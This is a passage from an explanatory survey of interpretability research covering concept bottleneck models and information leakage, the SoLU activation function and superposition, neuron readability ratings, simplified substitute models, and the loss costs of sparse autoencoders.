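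Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why this happens. Each score comes from a weighted sum of numbers that describe the input, so similar inputs get similar scores. Two kinds of digit might both score close to zero for "is a four", but with one typically at 0.01 and the other at 0.03, and the label predictor can learn that difference. In an artificial dataset where every concept value was "no", a simple classifier predicted the label from the raw scores with 98 per cent accuracy. With rounded scores its accuracy fell to 47 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

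Rounding a concept's score does not ensure that its name is right. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that influenced each bird concept. For "wing pattern" the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg. This happened with independent training too. The researchers suspect that heat maps may not suit these models, but the training labels could also explain the result. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings". A network could match these labels by recognising a crow and inferring its wing colour from the species. Its "black wings" score would then be accurate and the prediction would depend on it, but the score would measure whether the bird looks like a crow.

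### Rounding and side channels

The obvious remedy is to round every score, which researchers call using hard concepts, but this also removes information about the concept predictor's confidence, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one of two classes consisted of points whose concept was impossible to tell. A model with access to the predictor's confidence can easily identify that class, but rounding reduced accuracy from over 99 per cent to 52 per cent.

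To solve this, they ran the concept predictor many times, each time with a different random set of neurons switched off, then rounded the score from each run and averaged the results. If "striped belly" rounds to "yes" in six runs out of ten, its final score is 0.6. This restored accuracy to 95 per cent, while accuracy on the dataset with no informative concepts stayed near chance. Averaging the raw scores instead brought the leakage back.

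Lockhart and colleagues say that rounding prevents leakage completely. Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic, because they found that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. One rounded score can separate only two groups, but eight scores have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code. Independent training makes such a code less likely to matter, since the label predictor has learned only from true concept values, but it was also among the less accurate methods on the birds.

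Another remedy keeps the same concepts and adds a side channel of unlabelled numbers, so that the model can use extra information without encoding it in the concept scores. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that this channel may also encode a listed concept. A doctor who corrects the bone-spur score may then leave another estimate of bone spurs unchanged in the channel.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) tested models with residual channels of up to 64 numbers. It gave the models correct concepts and, in separate tests, disturbed the concepts or the channel. Together, these tests are more informative than correction alone, because if accuracy survives bad concepts but collapses when the channel changes, the named concepts contribute little to the decision. The paper reports that training methods designed to reduce overlap between the channel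 and the concepts improved the response to corrections while maintaining performance.

### Putting a number on leakage

Several groups have tried to measure leakage with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely answers. The mutual information I(a; b) is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b.

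Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish between a score that reveals too much about the label and one that reveals too much about other concepts. Writing c for a concept's true value and ĉ for the model's score, the measures are

label leakage = [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)

between-concept leakage = [I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) − I(c₁; c₂)] / √(H(ĉ₁) × H(ĉ₂)),

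with any negative result set to zero. Take the two species with wings and suppose they are equally common, so that H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of "has wings" is "yes" for both and gives no information about the species. The scores 0.91 and 0.90 give the species away completely, which is 1 bit. Label leakage is therefore (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask how much the scores reveal about the label to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

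leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

To estimate leakage, researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. The second classifier's advantage over the first is the estimate. In artificial data where the researchers controlled how much information leaked, the estimates followed the true trend in nearly all settings. However, some estimates were negative, although leakage itself cannot be negative, and the results depended on the type of classifier.

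The two approaches can disagree. If the wing score also reveals beak shape, and beak shape is on the list, Makonnen's measure does not count this because the true beak shape is already known. Parisini's between-concept measure is meant to detect it. However, Parisini's label measure subtracts one total from another, so it would be zero for a score that has lost some information about its own concept and gained the same amount from elsewhere.

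Parisini and colleagues report that their measures predict how well models respond to corrections, and do so better than earlier measures. They trace leakage to causes such as weak concept training, a label predictor of the wrong form and an incomplete list of concepts. In their example of an incomplete list, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may encode its estimate of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change that estimate without knowing it.

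*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) turns the label measure into a training penalty. Its model, f-CBM, reads images and text together. Alongside the usual two losses, training minimises the square of the label leakage, which penalises a score for carrying either more or less information about the label than the true concept does. Each concept also affects the answer along a learned curve instead of a straight line, which reduces how much the scores have to compensate for a label predictor that is too simple.

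In one experiment, the model sorted news articles into sport, music, food and technology. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" differed between articles about food, music and technology, although none of these topics has much to do with athletics. Later, with the penalty in force, the scores for the three topics were nearly the same.

The table gives accuracy and average label leakage for the smaller of the two networks tested. CT-CBM, an earlier method, uses a side channel during training and then removes it. The bird task had only 15 species.

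| Model | News accuracy | News leakage | Bird accuracy | Bird leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
| Independent training | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 70.2% | 0.029 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

On the news data, f-CBM removed nearly all the measured leakage while losing less than a percentage point of accuracy. On the bird data, it was 12 points less accurate than the ordinary model, even though the accompanying text descriptions were generated from the birds' attributes, and it leaked only slightly less than the other methods.

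A model trained to lower a measure will usually score well on it, so the correction test is more convincing. On the news data, f-CBM was the only method that kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts, while CT-CBM got worse. But the "true" values in this test were similarity scores that other networks computed. The experiment therefore shows that f-CBM is consistent with those networks' scores for "athletic performance", which a person might judge differently.

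### Concept layers added after training

Labelling every concept in every training image takes a lot of work. A method that requires less labelling keeps a trained network fixed, adds a layer that converts its activations into concept scores, and trains a new label predictor on those scores. The concept examples can come from another dataset. Alternatively, a model such as CLIP, which matches images with text, can label the images automatically.

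The explanation still describes a new model, because the ordinary model's own last layer never used the concept scores. It does seem closer to the ordinary model, since the two share their early layers, which make up most of the network.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how much accuracy depends on meaningful concepts. They replaced the concept layer with random weights, so that each "concept" was an arbitrary mixture of activations. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy approached that of the ordinary network as they added random concepts. Models with real concept lists of the same size did only slightly better. They found similar results on a bird dataset and two others, and earlier studies had also reported good accuracy with random concepts.

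A small example shows how meaningless concepts can work so well. Suppose an ordinary network decides from the sum of two activations, a + b. We replace these with two arbitrary scores and give them names:

"striped" = 2a + b

"furry" = a − b.

A new label predictor can compute (2 × striped − furry) / 3, which equals a + b. If a is 3 and b is 1, the scores are 7 and 2, which gives (14 − 2) / 3 = 4, the same as before. The new model makes the same decisions as the old one, but its explanation in terms of stripes and fur is nonsense. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if a network's activations vary in only m independent directions and its last layer is linear, m random scores are almost certainly enough to recover the activations.

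High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concept names are right. The random-concept control doesn't show that they are wrong either, so the researchers also examined the scores directly. They call a concept layer faithful if it minimises the expected error between its scores and the true concepts on the kind of images the model is meant for. This differs from Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of the word, because a layer could meet this definition even if the label predictor ignored half of its scores.

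By this definition, a layer can be unfaithful without any leakage. Suppose a detector for "striped" was trained on pictures of fabric and misses half of all zebras at random. Its score is often wrong, but the mistakes give the label predictor no extra information. A faithful layer can also leak. In one experiment, the scores matched the true concepts perfectly once rounded, but the label predictor still used information in the scores beyond those concepts.

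To see how a change in the images affects the names, the researchers used artificial pictures in which each object has a known shape, colour and texture, giving 36 classes such as "red striped square". They compared the trained label predictor with an ideal rule that treats every score as correct, so it labels an object that scores as red, striped and square a "red striped square".

| How the concept layer learned | Concepts correct | Accuracy with trained label predictor | Accuracy with ideal rule |
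|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, a quarter of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The layer that learned from abstract patterns was 98 per cent accurate on such patterns but only 77 per cent accurate on the task images. The trained label predictor compensated by learning what each score indicated in practice, regardless of the score's name. The labels were therefore still 100 per cent accurate, which hid the problem, but anyone who read the scores as an explanation would have been misled about most of the pictures.

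The last three rows show that the kind of labelling error matters more than the number of errors. A quarter of the labels were wrong in the random case, but the mistakes had nothing to do with the content of the pictures, so they cancelled out. The mathematical condition is that, for every concept and every neuron,

average of (label error × neuron's activation) = 0.

A labelling model that labels every image containing water as a boat breaks this condition. Its errors are large exactly when the "water" neurons are active, so the concept layer learns to detect water and label it as a boat. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from text descriptions, made systematic errors of this kind. The 4 per cent result may be worse than in practice, because Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs and these images were coloured shapes on a white background.

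The researchers can get a warning without labelling any concepts in the new images. They train a classifier to tell the images used to learn the concepts from the images of the task. If its error rate is e, they estimate the distance between the two sets as 2 × (1 − 2e). The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5) and 2 if it is never wrong. Its correlation with the extra errors the concept layer made on new images was above 0.9 for the artificial pictures and above 0.85 for bird photographs. The method assumes that the concept means the same thing in both sets.

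### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that most researchers are wrong to treat leakage as a fault to remove, because concept lists are almost never complete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is missing from its list. In the notation above, an incomplete list means that I(y; x | c) is greater than zero, so the input x still contains information about the label y after we know all the concepts c. Unless some of that information bypasses the named concepts, the model stays inaccurate. A language model with a concept layer, such as Steerling-8B, would face the same problem, since nobody can list everything that matters for predicting the next word.

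Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the scores must separate into a part that represents the named concept, which a person can overwrite, and a residual. Second, the residual must contain the information about the label that the concepts lack, and everything the named concept itself contributes must be in the overwritable part. If both conditions hold, a correction changes the concept and leaves the rest of the information intact.

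To encourage this, the paper adds a loss that measures the error in the answer when all the concept scores are replaced with their true values and the residual is left unchanged. The label predictor therefore learns to use true concepts, and the residual only needs to supply what they leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this loss gives a residual with as much of the missing information as possible. There is no such proof that the named information will end up in the right place. The paper suggests that it does because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected score is simpler than storing the same fact again elsewhere.

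The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model was trained independently, so it had little leakage. The other had a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers and was trained with the new loss. The side-channel model identified 73.3 per cent of the birds and the independent model 47.6 per cent, although their concept scores were about equally accurate. The leaky model also improved more when the researchers corrected its concepts. Without the new loss, some leaky models did not respond to corrections at all.

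Espinosa Zarlenga then asks in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable. For each species, the paper lists the five inputs with the largest weights in the label predictor. On average, the leaky model trained with the new loss shared 4.3 of the five with the independent model. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.5, and a leaky model trained without the new loss shared only 2.0 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the independent model counts as interpretable, the leaky one should too, because it uses the concepts in much the same way and even a partial explanation is useful. The independent model's explanation is also partial, since its concepts don't fully determine the species.

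This is a strong case for using leaky models to get accurate answers that experts can correct, but a much weaker case for trusting their explanations.

Comparing the weights proves little, because an input's effect on the answer is its weight multiplied by its value. Named concepts have scores between 0 and 1, while the numbers in the side channel can be any size. Multiplying all of those numbers by ten and dividing their weights by ten would leave every prediction the same but make the side channel look ten times less important. Many inputs with small weights can also have a larger combined effect than a few with large weights. Five concepts with a score of 1 and a weight of 2 add 10 to a species' total, whereas 500 unlabelled numbers with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.1 add 50.

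The accuracy figures suggest that the side channel matters a great deal. The leaky model scored 73.3% and the independent one 47.6%, so on at least a quarter of the photographs the leaky model was right and the independent one wrong. With several concepts corrected, the leaky model was also more accurate than the independent one was with every concept corrected, so it must have been using information that the 22 concepts don't contain.

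An explanation can be partial because it leaves out facts about the bird or because it leaves out part of what determined the model's decision. The 22 rounded concepts in an independent model don't capture everything that makes a bird a crow, but their values are all that the label predictor uses, so they account for its decision completely, even when the decision is wrong. In the leaky model, the concepts may account for most of a decision or very little of it, and the reader can't tell which.

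A model can evidently learn to accept corrections while most of its computation remains unreadable, so a successful correction proves little about how readable the model is. One of the paper's own experiments also shows this. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the new loss to 22 neurons in an otherwise opaque network that had no concept loss and no bottleneck. The network then improved when the researchers overwrote those neurons with true concept values.

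The paper acknowledges that leakage may badly affect corrections when the inputs shift, but it sets aside the related problem of misleading patterns in the training data as one that neural networks have in general. That problem matters particularly to a reader of explanations here, because if the side channel has learned to recognise a background, the list of concepts won't show it. Accurate concept scores, similar weights and successful corrections don't measure how much a decision depends on the side channel. Researchers could measure this by disturbing the side channel while holding the concepts fixed, as in the 2023 study of residuals.

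## An activation function that made some neurons readable and hid other features

The designer of a concept model with a side channel knows where that channel is, but a network can also develop one that nobody planned. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes what was probably such a case. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted each neuron in a transformer's perceptron layers to respond to a single feature. The designer of a concept bottleneck chooses the features in advance, but these researchers changed one function in the network, trained it as usual and then looked at what its neurons responded to.

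### How SoLU works

The activation function, which a neuron applies to its weighted sum, usually treats each neuron separately. Many transformers use GeLU, a smoothed version of the function that sets negative sums to zero. The replacement, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, makes each neuron's activation depend on the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the layer's sums. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each entry and divides each result by their total, so the softmax values add up to 1. The activation function then multiplies each entry of x by its softmax value.

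In a layer of four neurons with the sums (4, 1, 1, 1), the powers of e are 54.6 for the first neuron and 2.72 for each of the others, totaling 62.8. The softmax values are therefore 0.87 for the first neuron and 0.043 for each of the others, and the activations are (3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04). The ratio between the first neuron and each of the others has grown from 4:1 to about 80:1. With GeLU it would be less than 5:1.

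SoLU should discourage superposition, which spreads features over several neurons. Suppose a feature can produce either the sums (4, 0, 0, 0), using one neuron, or (2, 2, 2, 2), using four. Both have a strength of 4, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which keeps nearly all its strength, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a strength of only 1. Training should therefore favor giving important features their own neurons. But SoLU weakens the spread-out feature without removing it.

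### The capability cost and the added normalisation

With SoLU alone, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because SoLU suppresses features spread across many neurons, which an ordinary model would use.

Elhage and colleagues then added a normalisation step after SoLU. It subtracts the layer's average activation from each activation and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the activations vary. They hoped this would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. With this step added, the loss of capability disappeared. In models from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), the SoLU versions performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

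The table shows what normalisation does to one strong activation and to weak, spread-out activations.

| | One strong neuron | Weak, spread-out activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | (4, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5) |
| After SoLU | (3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | (0.31, 0.09, 0.31, 0.09) |
| After normalisation | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

In the right-hand column, the average after SoLU is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so normalisation turns 0.31 into 1 and 0.09 into −1. The largest activation on the left is 11 times the largest on the right after SoLU, but less than twice as large after normalisation, when the two lists have the same overall strength. The researchers interpreted the activations in the middle row, but the rest of the network receives those in the bottom row.

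Multiplying a whole list by ten does not change its normalised version, so the overall size of the activations at one word position has no effect on later layers. But a researcher who sorts passages by how strongly a neuron responds is relying on that size. (Removing neurons changes the average and the standard deviation too, so normalisation also complicates experiments that prune a network.)

### Rating 660 neurons

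Three of the paper's authors rated the neurons. For each model size (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), they judged 60 neurons from the SoLU version and 60 from the ordinary version, in random order and without knowing which version each neuron came from. They also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but not SoLU. For each neuron, a rater spent a minute or two looking at about 20 passages in which it responded strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest responses.

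In the models with up to 40 layers, the raters found about 35 per cent of ordinary neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons interpretable. The model with only the extra normalisation fell about halfway between, so SoLU itself may account for only part of the gain. At 64 layers, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent. With 60 neurons in each group, the difference is five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. The paper suggests that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

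The raters also disagreed about the ordinary models. One found about 20 per cent of the ordinary neurons interpretable and the other two found about 40 per cent, although all three found about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons interpretable. The stricter rater was less willing to overlook weak responses. SoLU shrinks weak responses before the raters see them, which may be why that rater saw a larger improvement.

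Some labels also matched the neuron's effect on the output, which is a stronger test. In a one-layer model, ignoring normalisation, a neuron can affect the output only by raising or lowering the scores of possible next words. One neuron seemed to respond to base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Consistent with that label, its output weights raised the scores of random-looking fragments in mixed case and lowered those of common English words. In larger models, the researchers found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and one for numbers that count people. They had previously made almost no progress in interpreting the first perceptron layer of ordinary models.

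### Evidence that the model used hidden features

Elhage and colleagues also examined the weaker responses of a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when these described parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak responses, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before it. We would expect this if normalisation strengthened features that SoLU had suppressed. However, the researcher studied only one neuron and did not sort the examples blind.

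Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered with normalisation, which can strengthen them again. This further suggests that the model uses those features. However, the researchers added normalisation because it makes networks easier to train, and easier training could explain some or all of the recovery. They believe hidden features explain at least part of it, but call the evidence for superposition circumstantial. A more direct test would be to set the weak activations to zero and measure how much performance the model loses.

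The paper calls SoLU "a double-edged sword for interpretability". The researchers suspect that many features the model needs to perform well remain in the weak activations, where they are arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model. These activations would then work like the side channel or residual of a concept model, except that nobody has marked them as separate. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood all the features. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement because it helped them understand more features than before.

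They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their rating method. A neuron's strongest responses may all fit one description while its weaker ones do not, and this is a bigger problem when designers try to make the strong responses look clean.

### What the share of readable neurons leaves out

Suppose that in a million words of text, a neuron responds strongly to "left" or "right" 1,000 times and weakly to unrelated things 200,000 times. Its 20 strongest responses all fit the label "left or right", so a rater would call it interpretable, but the label describes only about half a per cent of its responses. If normalisation makes many of the weak responses almost as large as the strong ones, the label leaves out most of what the neuron contributes to later layers. A new activation function could therefore make many more neurons earn this rating while the readable part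 of the computation stayed the same or shrank.

Ordinary neurons can also look readable if we examine only their strongest activations, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, with the features of a transcoder, a simpler substitute trained to imitate one of the model's layers. The neurons were about as easy to interpret as the transcoder's features at the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably by comparison when the examples came from the full range.

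Strong responses can even suggest a meaning that may not exist. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, reports that they often yield a plausible explanation for an arbitrarily chosen mixture of neurons. It also describes an experiment in which people gave the same mixture very different meanings when the examples came from different collections of texts.

A better measure would check what a component does as well as when it is active, and would count important components more heavily. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, built such a measure for individual weights. They set a weight to zero, find the words whose predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark". For the rule to pass, keeping the weight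 only where the rule applies must restore at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and keeping it only elsewhere must restore at most 25 per cent. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically.

The results depended heavily on the test text. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model, 12.0 per cent of the sampled weights passed on the text from which the language model had written the rules, but only 0.4 per cent passed reliably on new text. In a constrained model with about 99 per cent of its weights set to zero, the share of non-zero weights that passed fell from 37.3 to 15.0 per cent. That is still far higher than in Pythia-70m, but most of the constrained model's non-zero weights have no rule that passes. About a quarter of the constrained models' high-impact weights, those with a large effect on predictions, passed reliably.

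### Why a stricter limit may not be enough

Anthropic kept looking for designs that would prevent superposition, then gave up. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that they even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

Bricken and colleagues use a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off, to explain why training can give a neuron more than one meaning. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each always followed by its own word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's word with certainty, for a loss of 0. In the other three cases it splits its prediction evenly among three words,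 for a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. The average loss is 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the design could not produce a language model whose neurons all have a single meaning. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a finished model's activations down into features.

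*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also reports that many attempts to train readable activations performed worse than ordinary models and still let superposition "sneak through". Barez and colleagues see SoLU as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by removing most of its connections, instead of one layer's activations. SoLU is still used occasionally. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) applies it to small image networks, again to reduce the overlap between features.

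*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) returns to limiting activations, but with a stricter rule. Each perceptron layer of its small language model keeps only the 8 largest of 8,192 activations at each word position and sets the rest to exactly zero, so rescaling cannot recover features from them.

The readability test had GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, describe a neuron from its strongest responses and then use the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new examples. Across 100 neurons, the predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 50 per cent for guessing. The test still favours strong responses, because it selects active examples in proportion to their strength.

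The ordinary model reached that loss with only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. The researchers used 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons to estimate that lowering the limit from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the loss the same.

They also tested how much of a prediction a few neurons could explain. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept 95 per cent of that probability with only 11 neurons left on, and 20 per cent with only those 11 switched off. For 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to keep 95 per cent of the original probability. This is better evidence about the computation than a count of readable neurons, although it leaves out attention. The model has only five layers and was trained on short children's stories, so it may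 have had little need to combine features in one neuron.

### What SoLU models reveal about ordinary ones

A SoLU model and an ordinary model can perform equally well on ordinary tests and still differ inside. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) tested this by using a trained linear layer to join the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another. At every layer tested, predictions got worse by a larger amount when the early layers came from the SoLU model than when they came from the ordinary one.

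Explanations of SoLU neurons may therefore not carry over to other models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that explains neurons by mapping the word sequences that activate them. It works for many neurons in SoLU models, but the survey notes that such models are uncommon and that the method fails for more complex neurons in the later layers of large models.

Researchers may not need a special activation function to learn something from neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in ordinary language models, circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement, without additional training.

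## Simpler substitutes for the layers of a trained model

Researchers can also replace part of an ordinary model with something simpler and explain the replacement. The rest of the model is unchanged, so the result should resemble the original more than a model trained from scratch under a constraint does. Researchers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. But these inputs are usually similar to the ones used to build the substitute, and the two versions may behave differently on other inputs.

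### Agreement on familiar and shifted inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on small transformers that had learned to close brackets. The training data were 200,000 strings such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the latest unmatched opening bracket and choose the same type. The two-layer model learned a method that people can follow. Its first attention layer computes the nesting depth of each position, and its second finds the latest position at the right depth.

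For each position, the second attention layer computes two lists of 32 numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies the current position's query by each available key, entry by entry, and adds up the products for each key. The positions with the highest totals get most of the attention.

To simplify this step, the researchers used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the keys and queries vary most, and kept only the top few. They also grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. In a separate experiment, they left the keys and queries unchanged and gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

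With only four dimensions left, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100 per cent of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who compared the two only on familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions explained the layer, and wrongly expected the original to fail on new patterns.

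The substitute that gave all the attention to one position had the opposite problem and overstated how well the original model handled deep nesting. It matched the original well on new patterns, but was slightly more accurate on brackets nested more than ten deep, where the original closed about 75 per cent correctly.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the top directions capture coarse properties, such as whether the depth is odd or even. In a short string, that may be enough to find the right bracket. If a string has unmatched brackets at depths 3 and 5, the model also needs to tell these two odd depths apart, and the simplification may drop the numbers that distinguish them because they vary too little in the data.

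The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java and simplified one attention component at a time, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was largest when they simplified a component that helps copy words from earlier in the text, as in the A B C A B example. On repeated words, this reduced agreement to 75 per cent for Java and to as little as 61 per cent for the other languages.

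Shifting to Java functions with deeper nesting did not worsen agreement, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would produce larger gaps.

### Rebuilding activations from a few features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of features. It can have far more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few should be active at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives a common version:

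f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × sum of (fᵢ × |dᵢ|)

Here x is the list of activations, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first line computes how active each feature is, and the second uses those values to rebuild the activations as x̂. Each feature i adds its direction dᵢ, a column of W₂, to the result in proportion to its activity. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on active features, weighted by the constant λ. Other versions keep only a fixed number of the most active features instead of using a penalty.

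The earlier toy example stored French text, legal text and recipes in two neurons, as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for each direction, uses the same numbers in both steps, and sets b₁ and b₂ to zero. For French text, only the French feature is active, and the autoencoder rebuilds (1, 0) exactly.

A French contract produces the activations (0.5, 0.87) and, as before, scores only 0.5 for French and 0.5 for law. The autoencoder finds the right two features, but it rebuilds the activations as 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87), or about (0.25, 0.43), which is half their original values. The rest of the model would therefore behave differently if it received the rebuilt activations, even though the features are labeled correctly.

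Researchers have applied the method to very large models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes autoencoders for OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The page for *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT*, part of an open collection, lists sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### What the substitution costs

To see how much the errors matter, researchers replace one layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, run the remaining layers as usual and measure the increase in prediction loss. The newest figures come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). The table shows six of its nine models, with loss in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

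| Model | Original loss | Increase with autoencoder | Increase with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

An increase of 0.08 multiplies the probability of the correct next word by about 0.92 (e^−0.08) on a typical prediction. For Pythia-6.9B, the factor is about 0.79.

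The bypass takes the direction along which activations vary most and restores it separately from the autoencoder's features. This removed 44 per cent of the added loss in Qwen-2.5-7B, but at most 11 per cent in the other models. It also works like a side channel, because information in that direction no longer has to pass through the features.

Many papers report the share of loss recovered instead. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

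(loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activations) / (loss with zeros − original loss),

where "loss with zeros" is the loss after setting all of the layer's activations to zero. This can make a large error look small. Suppose that zeroing the layer in Pythia-6.9B raised its loss to 12. The share recovered would be (12 − 3.205) / (12 − 2.967), or 97 per cent. That sounds close to perfect, but only because a model with a whole layer of its residual stream set to zero can hardly predict anything.

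A more informative measure is how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the autoencoder inserted. The Pythia models make this easy to estimate because they come in many sizes but were trained on the same text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their number of parameters. With the autoencoder, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, which took about a fifth of the compute to train. By this measure, rebuilding the activations of a single layer cancels the benefit of about four-fifths of the larger model's training compute.

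The same increase in loss is equivalent to removing more training compute from a larger model, because each further improvement takes more training. If we assume that loss falls steadily with the logarithm of compute between neighbouring Pythia sizes, an increase of 0.108 is equivalent to removing about a quarter of Pythia-1.4B's compute. For Pythia-6.9B, it would be equivalent to removing more than half. These are rough estimates from one autoencoder per model, and a better autoencoder would increase the loss less.

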